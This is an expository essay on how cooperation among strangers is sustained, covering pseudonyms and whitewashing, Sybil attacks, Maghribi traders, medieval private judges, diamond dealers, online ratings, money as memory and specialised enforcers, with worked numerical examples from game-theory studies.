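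Depending on the payoffs, even perfectly patient people may all cooperate, never cooperate, or settle into a fixed mixture of cooperators and cheaters. For cooperation to survive, cooperators sometimes have to turn down some offers from strangers. This leaves some honest people without partners, but it harms cheaters more because they need a new partner every round. Lucier and colleagues therefore offer an explanation for why a small minority of cheaters persists in an otherwise cooperative society.

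### Whether the option to leave helps overall

Despite the delay, *Repeated games with partner choice* found that simulated evolution produced 42 per cent more cooperation when players could leave, averaged over a wide range of benefits and continuation probabilities. The figure depends on the range chosen, but cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave for every combination tested.

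One reason is that leaving makes it easier for cooperation to begin. A lone tit-for-tat player among constant refusers loses 1 to each new partner. But suppose the refusers all happen to leave after one round, which doesn't change their payoffs. A player who refuses once, stays if the partner stays, and then helps loses nothing to these refusers and gains from meeting anyone with the same strategy. This works even if partnerships are likely to be short.

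Leaving a partner who refuses to cooperate, instead of staying and refusing in return, has the disadvantage of freeing that partner to find another victim. But in the simulated evolution in *Repeated games with partner choice*, players who leave do better than players who stay and retaliate, except when players who always refuse are so common that both are losing to them anyway.

These results depend on new partners knowing nothing about each other. Some earlier research on opting out assumed that everyone knew everyone else's last move. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) remove that assumption, so their players have to choose their first move without knowing what a new partner has done before, and can respond only to what that partner then does.

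### Newcomers who pay dues

A public record of everyone's conduct can make this caution unnecessary only if cheaters can't get new names, because a cheater who leaves a partner keeps the same record only under the same name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies a population with a complete public record, in which names are free and no one can tell a person with a new name from a newcomer.

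If names were permanent, people could help everyone except those who had cheated in the previous round, and nobody would gain by cheating. But when people can change names freely, a cheater can return the next day as a newcomer and receive help. Escaping a bad record this way is called whitewashing.

Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers must "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer helps, but the veteran sometimes refuses to. Two veterans help each other, as do two newcomers. A veteran who cheats and then changes names has to pay these dues again as a newcomer.

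In the running example, suppose a tenth of the population leaves each round and is replaced by new people, and a veteran gains 1 by cheating. To outweigh this gain, veterans must refuse newcomers about 40 per cent of the time. This lowers the average payoff from 2 to about 1.93, a loss of less than 4 per cent, compared with 19 per cent when partners hold back without a record and people have the same chance of staying from one round to the next. The loss is smaller because veterans whose partners leave can show their record to the next partner instead of starting again. A refusal also loses only the return favour, since the veteran still benefits from the newcomer's favour.

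Dues can take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but sent goods to established buyers at once. When people traded playing cards online, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first.

### Why mistakes make the loss permanent

It seems unfair to penalize honest newcomers when nobody has done anything wrong. A population that never made mistakes could avoid penalizing them by welcoming newcomers unless a veteran had cheated in the previous round. The threat of turning on newcomers would deter veterans from cheating, so nobody would ever have to carry it out.

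But people press the wrong key, lose their connection or misjudge a situation. If 5,000 people each make one mistake in 1,000 rounds, fewer than one round in a hundred passes without a mistake. Newcomers would then be under suspicion almost all the time. A few malicious people would have the same effect.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, when mistakes are rare but the population is large enough for some to occur regularly, no equilibrium does significantly better than paying dues. Veterans must expect to do enough better than newcomers that they won't cheat and start again, and the least wasteful way to ensure this is to transfer benefits from newcomers to veterans. Starting with small favours wastes more, because no one receives what the newcomer gives up. The proof assumes that a favour gives the recipient twice what the giver loses and that fewer than three people in ten leave each round,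 but the reasoning does not seem to depend on those numbers.

The model leaves out newcomers who would rather stay away than pay. Friedman and Resnick describe an online group for about 400 parents of premature babies. A girl who said she was 15 had deceived the group for months, and afterwards members agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were parents of premature babies. The suspicion put off some newcomers. Losing them could be much worse for a support group than a slightly lower average payoff.

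### How much to trust a stranger

Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, examine whitewashing as a strategy that competes with others in an evolving population. Their whitewasher always refuses to help and changes names after every meeting. Against tit-for-tat players, who always help a stranger, it earns a payoff of 3 in every round. Even if the residents help strangers only some of the time, the whitewasher still does better than they do, unless they never help strangers.

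Charging for new names can protect tit-for-tat. At δ = 0.9, whitewashing is less profitable than cooperation once a new name costs more than about 1.11. Between 1.11 and 3, someone determined to cheat would still change names every time, but would earn less than an honest player. Above 3, a cheater does better keeping the old name and receiving no help than buying a new one.

Feldman and Chuang also consider people who use image scoring and help strangers with probability *p*. If half the population starts with a good reputation, these people can defeat whitewashers only if *p* is below one half. But once the whitewashers have gone, the average payoff is proportional to *p*, so people who help strangers 40 per cent of the time get only 40 per cent of what they could have had.

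Much of this loss probably comes from image scoring, since refusing a stranger damages a person's reputation. Suppose observers excuse such refusals, as simple standing excuses refusals of known cheaters. If people know a partner's reputation nine times in ten and help strangers 40 per cent of the time, they will help in 94 per cent of meetings. Over one turn in each role, a rare whitewasher averages 1.2 and an honest person averages 1.88. Caution towards strangers therefore reduces helping much less when people do not condemn each other for it.

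### What an entry fee changes

A community can charge a fee for each name, so that newcomers pay their dues in money. If members share the proceeds, nothing is wasted, and veterans can help newcomers from the start. But members might then stay only to collect their share, and people who expect to leave soon might not get their fee back. The community could give the money to charity instead, but then the fee is a real loss to everyone who joins.

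The larger difficulty is that people value money differently. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a unit of money matters a hundred times as much to poor members as to rich ones. In the favour game, with a tenth of the members leaving each round, a fee must be at least 111 units to stop a rich member from cheating and buying a new name. A poor member can expect to earn only 20 in total, so would not join. A fee low enough for poor members to join would not stop rich members from cheating.

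Communities can also make registration slow and tedious. That might seem fairer than a fee, but unlike a fee, the time newcomers spend goes to nobody. Communities could instead require a deposit that members lose if they cheat, but then someone has to decide who cheated, which a plain fee does not require.

### One person with many names

A whitewasher uses one name after another, dropping each after cheating. Someone can also hold many names at once and make them act together. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by the computer scientist John Douceur, analyses this problem in networks of computers that store one another's files. A user might keep copies of a file on five computers for safety, but if one person controls all five, that person can destroy every copy. The attack is named after a book about a woman said to have multiple personalities.

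A person with many names can defeat defences that work against whitewashing. Two of their names can report favours to each other that nobody performed, so both gain a good record without helping anyone. If the person owns half the veteran names, they get back half the dues that their new names pay. They can also use the extra names to win votes. In the expulsion experiment at Brown, half the votes in a group of 16 were enough to expel someone. A member with 14 extra names would have held 15 of 30 votes and could have expelled anybody.

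Douceur asked whether the participants in a network could detect false names without a central authority. One method is to require a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power to be solved for every name. But a person with 50 times the power of the weakest honest participant can solve 50 puzzles and pass for 50 people. If the puzzles come at different times, one computer can solve them in turn for any number of names. Another method is to accept a new name when enough existing participants vouch for it, but a person with enough false names can use them to vouch for more. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, one person can always pass for several, except under unrealistic assumptions about people's resources and how well they can coordinate.

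An entry fee limits how many names a person can afford, but it has the same weakness as the puzzles, since the rich can afford more. A fee high enough to deter whitewashing may also be too low to prevent this attack, because a whitewasher gains only 1 from each new name, while someone who controls a vote may gain much more.

### One name for each person

Friedman and Resnick propose issuing each person a single, permanent name for use throughout a community. People could still use ordinary names, but others would refuse to help them, so anyone who wanted to be trusted would use the issued name. Cheaters could then no longer escape their records, and newcomers would not have to accept poor treatment before being trusted. Issuing only one name per person would also prevent anyone from holding many trusted names, provided that the issuer could tell people apart.

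The names need not reveal their owners. Friedman and Resnick describe a method that uses encryption, which they explain with an envelope and carbon paper. Maria writes the name she has chosen on a sheet and seals it in an envelope with carbon paper. She signs the outside and sends it to an office, which checks that she has not applied before and adds its own signature. The carbon paper copies the office's signature onto the sheet. Maria can then use the sheet to prove that her name is genuine, while the office knows that she has a name but not which one.

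The office could still guess Maria's name if a new one appeared just after she applied, so she should wait a random length of time before using it. The office also has to recognise her, and Friedman and Resnick assume that everyone already has a secure way to prove who they are. People without documents could be shut out even if they are honest, and anyone who could forge documents could obtain extra names.

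Maria can use a different name in each community, so members of her chess club cannot find her in a support group for people with AIDS. This privacy weakens deterrence, because someone expelled from one community can join another with a clean record. If several support groups agreed to share one set of names, a person expelled from one would find it harder to disrupt the others. But anyone who learned who was behind a name could follow that person through all the groups.

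A name that nobody can replace is also hard on people who lose it or get a bad record by mistake. Forgiveness can help with mistaken records. In Friedman and Resnick's model, people refuse a cheater for only one round, so a permanent name need not bring a permanent penalty. A lost name is harder to deal with, because an office that issues replacements has to make sure the old name stops working, and under the envelope method it does not know which name that is. People could also sell or lend their names, which would let a buyer act as several people again.

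Strict identification is therefore hardest to justify where dues would work nearly as well. In the running example, dues reduce the average payoff by less than 4 per cent if a tenth of the population leaves each round, and by 10 per cent if a quarter does. A community that few people leave may reasonably prefer to rely on wariness of newcomers instead. The case for one name per person is stronger where people come and go quickly. It is also stronger where decisions depend on counting votes or recommendations, because making newcomers wait does not stop one person from using many names.

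## What large societies add to ostracism

A permanent name stops a cheater from escaping a bad record, but somebody still has to collect the record, show it to strangers and give them a reason to act on it. Merchants, judges and websites have done this in different ways. Money instead lets strangers trade while knowing much less about one another's past.

### The Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century, the Maghribis, a group of Jewish merchants, traded across the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could not travel with every cargo, so he relied on agents in places such as Sicily and Tunisia. An agent could disappear with the goods or report a lower price than he had received. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) defends the view that agents stayed honest mainly because other Maghribis would hear about any cheating and refuse to hire the cheat.

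In Greif's model, a merchant who has lost nothing to a cheating agent still refuses to hire him, however capable he is, because an agent whom everyone else shuns has less to lose by cheating again. This holds even if he is no more dishonest by nature than other agents.

Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 10, δ is 0.9, and each round one job in five ends for reasons nobody can control, such as a bankruptcy. An agent in good standing finds new work at once, so his wages from today on are worth ten times the wage, and a wage of 1 is enough to keep him honest. A shunned agent will have no work once his present job ends, so his wages are worth only about 3.6 times the wage, and an employer would have to pay him 2.8 to keep him honest. Merchants therefore save money by refusing to hire him, as long as they expect one another to refuse. If they expect only the victim to refuse, he has as much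 to lose as any other agent, and they have no reason to avoid him. Greif thinks the Maghribis expected one another to refuse, while the merchants of Genoa, who relied more on courts, expected only the victim to refuse.

The evidence comes mostly from letters found in a synagogue in Fustat. When people accused the trader Abūn ben Sadaqa of embezzlement, he complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, concluded that Abūn cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. A Tunisian trader reported that after someone accused him, people who owed him money withheld it. His accuser had appealed to a court several times without result, and threatened to publicise the matter among Jewish communities in the east and west.

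Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They accept that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates, but say the network was open to outsiders and had no clear membership. In their view, the Maghribis relied on both reputation and courts, much as European merchants did.

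Part of the dispute is about what the letters mean. Edwards and Ogilvie say that Abūn's accusers went to a court of law, while Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, meant any hall where people gathered. Greif also says he never denied that the Maghribis used courts. Courts could make cheating public and help define it, which would strengthen the threat of exclusion. But he finds only four legal disputes about agents in the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite, all in Jewish courts.

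Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the surviving documents are too unrepresentative to show how important courts were. If so, the documents also cannot support the claim that the legal system was the main means of enforcement. According to Greif's summary, *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Edwards and Ogilvie made that claim in 2008 and moved away from it in later versions.

The letters are good evidence that accusations reached people who had no part in a dispute and changed their behavior, but weaker evidence that the Maghribis formed a group with a definite boundary. In *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)*, the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein suggests that a network could work without such a boundary. She describes the traders as clusters joined by bridges, and argues that the facts raised by Greif's critics leave his central insight intact.

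A network of this kind provides information about its members, but an outsider has no reputation within it to lose. *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* proposes that strangers can signal before trading that they are socially closer than they seem, and uses trade between groups in precolonial Africa as an example. Like the gifts between new partners, such a signal would deter cheating only if having to repeat it with every new victim made cheating unprofitable.

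### Judges who could not force anyone to pay

Merchants who cannot follow everyone's dealings can pay someone else to keep track. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, model a private judge inspired by the law merchant, the commercial rules that medieval merchants are said to have developed for themselves. In the model, no two traders meet twice. Without the judge, they know nothing about each other's past, so everyone cheats.

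The judge keeps a list of people who have not paid fines. Before a deal, each trader can pay to find out whether the other is on it. If one trader then cheats, the other can pay to complain, and the judge, who can establish what happened, orders the cheater to pay the victim a fine as compensation. Nobody can force the cheater to pay, but a cheater who doesn't pay stays on the list forever.

The table applies this to the favour game, where two honest traders earn 2 each. Consulting the judge costs 0.2, complaining costs 0.5, and the fine is 1.5.

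| Step | What it costs the trader | Why the trader does it |
|---|---|---|
| **Consult the judge** | 0.2 | Otherwise the partner refuses to deal, and the trader cannot complain later |
| **Deal honestly** | 1 | Cheating leads to a fine of 1.5 |
| **Complain about a cheater** | 0.5 | The victim receives 1.5 |
| **Pay the fine** | 1.5 | A trader with an unpaid fine loses all later trade, worth 1.8 a round |

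Victims complain only if they expect cheaters to pay, and cheaters pay only if future partners will consult the list. Milgrom and colleagues give traders a reason to consult the list by allowing only traders who have consulted it to complain. Traders pay the 0.2 to protect themselves, but in doing so they also help deter people from cheating others.

The fine has to be large enough to deter cheating and make complaining worthwhile, but small enough that the cheater would rather pay it than give up trading. In the example, a fine of 1.5 works if δ is at least about 0.45. A fine of 3 would cover the victim's loss from being cheated, though not the cost of complaining, and it requires a δ of at least 0.63. Below that, the cheater would rather give up trading, and the victim, expecting no money, would not complain.

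The system can still work when cheating is very tempting. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating earns seven times as much as an honest deal, a consultation takes a third of the honest profit, complaining costs three times that profit, and half of any compensation is lost in the transfer. Traders remain honest if δ is at least 0.9. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so traders pay only for consultations.

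### Whether the judge is honest

A judge could threaten to put an honest trader on the list unless the trader paid a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can resist if they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand again. A trader who refuses misses one round of trade, and the judge loses a fee. In the favour game, if δ is at least 0.61, refusing is better than paying even a tiny bribe and then cheating. The model does not solve the harder problem of stopping people with unpaid fines from bribing the judge to hide the fines.

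The lecture notes *Economic Governance 2* (Dixit, 2007) consider someone who sells information about traders for profit. The seller could take a bribe from a customer's partner to let the partner cheat the customer. If the discount rate is 10 per cent, the seller stays honest in the favour game only if the regular fee is at least 0.1, since a smaller income would not be worth protecting. The fee also cannot exceed 1.9, or customers would have too little to lose by cheating. The two limits meet when the discount rate reaches 100 per cent, and at higher rates no fee keeps everyone honest.

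### Courts at the Champagne fairs

Milgrom and colleagues had in mind the fairs of Champagne, a county in what is now France, which were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. They thought that the fairs controlled who could enter, and that this served the same purpose as a consultation, since any merchant admitted had no unpaid fines.

The historical evidence fits the model poorly. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2011), Edwards and Ogilvie find that public courts enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and had appointed wardens for the fairs by the 1170s. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also use town and church courts, and competition between all these courts gave each a reason to judge fairly. *‘The Law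 Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, a review published by Truth on the Market, notes that some researchers doubt whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code.

Exclusion still mattered in Champagne, where the ruler used it against whole towns. In the early 1240s, people from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed some merchants on their way to the fairs. The count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant unless the victims received compensation. Such a threat gives the robbers' own town a reason to find them, so a ruler can make it without knowing who they are. It can also ruin merchants who have done nothing wrong.

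Greif has argued that medieval towns enforced contracts in a similar way. If a merchant defaulted on a debt to a merchant from another town, and his own town's court did nothing, the creditor's town could seize the goods of any merchant from the debtor's town. Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account too as an explanation of how the Champagne fairs worked. The model of private judges shows that a list of offenders could support trade without force, but the fairs are a poor example of merchants trading without it.

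The model also covers only one trading centre. Milgrom and colleagues point out that a merchant could cheat at a smaller fair and return to Champagne in good standing. They suggest that merchant guilds and colonies of foreign traders helped carry information between places, but do not model this.

### Diamond dealers

Diamond dealers offer a more recent example of private judges. They often hand over valuable stones on credit, and a court can do little about a dealer who has left the country with them. Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes how members of New York's Diamond Dealers Club agreed to take disputes to the club's own arbitrators. The club kept the proceedings secret if the loser paid. Otherwise, it could post the loser's name and picture and inform diamond exchanges in other countries.

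Barak Richman, another legal scholar, explained in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage* (2006) why this threat was so strong among Jewish dealers in New York. Many dealers hoped to pass the business on to their children, so they cared about their reputation even near retirement. Brokers and cutters from strictly Orthodox communities also risked their standing among relatives and neighbours if they cheated. The club added arbitration and publicity to these existing reasons to be honest.

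That combination would be hard to reproduce among strangers, and it can also weaken over time. In *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017), Richman described the decline of trust-based exchange in the trade. Lower profits are one reason exclusion can stop deterring theft. Suppose a dealer holds stones worth 100 that belong to someone else, and δ is 0.99. If honest trade earns 2 a round, the dealer's future in the business is worth 198, so stealing the stones does not pay. If profits fall to 1 a round, that future is worth only 99, and stealing pays even if news of the theft still reaches every exchange in the world.

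### When trade spreads beyond the reach of news

Merchant networks also weaken when trade grows faster than the flow of information. In *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (2003), Dixit models traders spread around a circle. They meet people nearby more often than people far away, but distant partners offer larger gains. Each trader has two meetings, and someone who cheats at the first does worse at the second if the new partner has heard about it. The new partner is less likely to have heard if they are far from the victim.

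In a small enough world, everyone is honest with everyone else. Once the world grows past that size, people usually become less honest even at distances where they used to be honest. Suppose a trader is only just willing to deal honestly with the person opposite them on the circle. If the circle grows, that position splits into two at the same distance from the trader, with newcomers between them. Cheating someone at one of these positions is safer than cheating the person opposite used to be, because people at the other may not find out. A cheater could also lose valuable trade with the newcomers, but in Dixit's calculations this effect is smaller for plausible values, unless news travels very well.

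An outside enforcer could make everybody honest, but traders would have to pay for the enforcement. The table uses Dixit's formula for the average benefit of honesty. It assumes that with each unit of distance, meetings become about 2.7 times rarer and gains become about 1.6 times as large, and that enforcement costs each trader 1. The figures in the second column are illustrative, because the true figures depend on how news travels.

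| Distance to the farthest person | Distance up to which people are honest without an enforcer | Benefit without an enforcer | Benefit with an enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| **2** | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| **4** | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| **Very large** | 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

At a distance of 2, honesty has already declined, but hiring an enforcer is not yet worth the cost. Enforcement is worth its cost by a distance of 4, but in this example traders never regain the 1.24 they had in the small world. Dixit concludes that worlds of intermediate size do worst.

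*Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* argues that monitoring and communication become more expensive as a network grows, whereas making laws and setting up courts is largely a fixed cost, so courts are cheaper in a large enough network. Its model compares worlds of different sizes but does not explain how people in a growing one would agree to pay for courts.

A federation of small groups might delay the need for anything beyond ostracism. Dixit's *Two-Tier Market Institutions* models monitors who each watch a local market and tell the other monitors about cheating there. Traders then need to trust only their local monitor for news of distant strangers. Diamond exchanges similarly pass on the names of dealers who do not pay.

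### Online ratings

Websites make it easy to collect reports about traders and show them to everyone, wherever they are. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Paul Resnick and three colleagues had an established seller of vintage postcards offer matched lots under the seller's usual name and under new names. Buyers paid about 8 per cent more for lots offered under the usual name.

This premium gives sellers something to lose, though not enough to deter every fraud. A seller who keeps the payment for a card worth $100 and never sends it gains about $100. If the only penalty is losing an 8 per cent premium on each later sale, the seller would have to make 13 sales at the same price before the losses exceeded that gain. A seller who is about to leave the market may not expect to make 13 more sales, so websites also hold payments, refund buyers or close accounts.

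Ratings also depend on people being willing to complain. eBay originally let buyers and sellers give each other negative ratings, so a buyer who complained risked receiving one in return. Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels examined this retaliation in *Engineering Trust* (2013). In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Buyers could then complain without this risk, but sellers could no longer use ratings to warn each other about dishonest buyers.

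Raters may be too kind even without a threat of revenge. In *Reputation Inflation*, Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden found that ratings in an online labour market rose over the years by more than better work could explain. When nearly everyone has a high score, a slightly lower one can seriously harm a worker, which makes raters still more reluctant to give it. Such uniformly high scores also give strangers little help in choosing whom to trust.

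Some sellers buy good ratings. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through Facebook groups. Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were recruiting. Afterwards, ratings fell and more buyers left one-star reviews, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

Bought reviews raise a product's rating most easily when it has few genuine ones. To raise an average of 3.5 stars to 4.5, a seller needs 20 five-star reviews if there are 10 genuine ratings, but 2,000 if there are 1,000. But buyers still bear the loss until enough of them have complained, and by then the seller may have moved on to another product. Checking that reviewers bought the product does not prevent sellers from buying reviews, because a seller can refund the reviewer the price.

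### Money instead of memory

With money, a stranger can reward a favour at once. A helper who receives a token can later exchange it for someone else's help, so neither of them needs to know what the other did before. The token replaces a record of past help, because holding one suggests that its owner has helped somebody. The economist Narayana Kocherlakota made this comparison in *Money Is Memory* (1998).

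The favour game shows why this can work in a large population. Suppose half the people hold one worthless token each, and nobody can hold more than one. Each round pairs people at random and chooses one of each pair to need help. If that person has a token and the other does not, they exchange it for a favour. A helper loses 1 now and gains a token that will later buy a favour worth 3. On average a token adds 2/(2 − δ) to its holder's prospects, so helping pays if

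2δ/(2 − δ) ≥ 1,

which means δ ≥ 2/3. Unlike the threshold for contagion, this one does not depend on the size of the population.

But the arrangement wastes opportunities, because an exchange happens only when the person who needs help has a token and the helper has none. This is true of only a quarter of meetings, so people receive a quarter of the benefits they would get if everyone always helped. Letting people hold more tokens would allow more exchanges, but someone who ran out would still get no help, even after helping others many times. People must also expect strangers to keep accepting tokens, since otherwise no one would help in return for one.

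Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni tested how worthless tokens affect cooperation in *Money and Trust Among Strangers* (2013). Participants repeatedly had the chance to help anonymous people. Without tokens, they helped less in larger groups, although the payoffs from cooperation and what participants could observe were the same in groups of every size. When the experimenters introduced tokens, participants began giving them in return for help and demanding them before helping. Cooperation then did not decline in larger groups.

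In theory, participants could have cooperated fully without the tokens by using the contagion strategy, so the experiment supports the view that strangers use money because they do not trust one another to follow such a strategy. *Money Is More Than Memory* (2020), by the same researchers, compared tokens with records of past conduct and found that their effects differed, although in theory a record should do everything money does. A token may be easier to use because it makes the next step clear, whereas people have to interpret a record.

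Money lets people reward a favour immediately, but this removes the need for trust only if the buyer can also judge the favour immediately. Someone who pays a builder in advance, or who may not discover until a year later that the roof leaks, still has to trust the builder.

### Courts and specialised enforcers

A private judge can only add a cheater to a list, but a court backed by police can seize the cheater's property. Milgrom and colleagues argue that the main benefit of state courts was that traders no longer had to look up every partner before a deal, because the courts could collect fines by force. In the earlier example, each trader would save 0.2 a round but would have to pay taxes to support the courts.

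Mediocre courts can make matters worse by weakening the threat to end a relationship. Suppose two people earn 2 each per round by trading on trust, and switch to a court-enforced contract once either cheats. If the contract is worth nothing, they can trust each other when δ is at least 1/3. If it is worth 1 a round, the threshold rises to 1/2, and at 1.5 it rises to 2/3. People whose δ is 0.6 would therefore earn 2 with useless courts but only 1.5 with courts that make the contract worth 1.5. Dixit's lecture notes give the general result that a partial improvement in formal contracts makes informal agreements harder to sustain.

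In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2018) ask when a community should stop using exclusion altogether and leave punishment to specialists. In their model, ordinary members decide how much to contribute to one another's welfare, and enforcers can harm someone who contributes too little, at a loss to themselves. Enforcers also benefit from cooperation, and everyone stops cooperating if the enforcers fail to punish a cheater.

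Withdrawing cooperation while enforcers punish a cheater takes away part of the enforcers' reward for acting, so combining the two may not be best. Suppose cooperation is worth 2 a round to each person and δ is 0.9. An enforcer would then accept a loss of up to 18 to save all future cooperation. If members stopped cooperating for the next round whether or not the enforcer acted, the cheater would lose 1.8, but the enforcer would accept a loss of only up to 16.2. The table shows the largest total loss the cheater could face.

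| Harm to the cheater for each unit the enforcer gives up | Enforcer punishes and cooperation continues | Enforcer punishes and cooperation stops for a round |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 9 | 9.9 |
| **1** | 18 | 18 |
| **2** | 36 | 34.2 |

When punishment is efficient, it is better to punish the cheater once and return to cooperation immediately. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove this for a case in which every unit the enforcer gives up harms the cheater by at least one unit. When punishment is less efficient, they find that the community should add some punishment of its own. If members can exclude only the cheater, this added punishment is ostracism. If punishment is extremely inefficient, enforcers contribute almost nothing.

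Specialists also make accidental collapse less likely than under contagion. With an enforcer, cooperation breaks down only if somebody cheats by mistake and the enforcer then fails to respond. If each of these happens one time in 100, both happen one time in 10,000.

Enforcers also need a reason to do their work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest a hierarchy in which senior enforcers discipline junior ones. No one disciplines those at the top, so they must fear that the public will stop cooperating if they neglect their duty. Community enforcement therefore remains, but it is directed at a few officials instead of every cheater.

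This is an advantage if the public can watch a few officials more easily than millions of strangers. But the simplest version of the model assumes that everyone sees everything. When people see only their own encounters, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that one-time punishment by enforcers still does better than contagion alone if punishment is efficient enough or people are patient enough. Even then, the threat against enforcers is that everyone will stop cooperating, and six people in Duffy and Xie's laboratory could not make a similar threat work.

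An enforcer who can punish cheaters can also threaten honest people, a problem that Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention but do not model separately. Dixit's lecture notes show how much a private enforcer, such as a mafia boss, could charge even without breaking a promise to customers. Suppose honest trade is worth 2 to each person, and trade in which both sides cheat is still worth 0.5. Enforcement then adds 1.5, but once everyone else is a customer, the enforcer can charge up to 2, because a person who refuses to pay has no protection against being cheated and has to stop trading. Everyone may therefore pay and end up worse off than without an enforcer.
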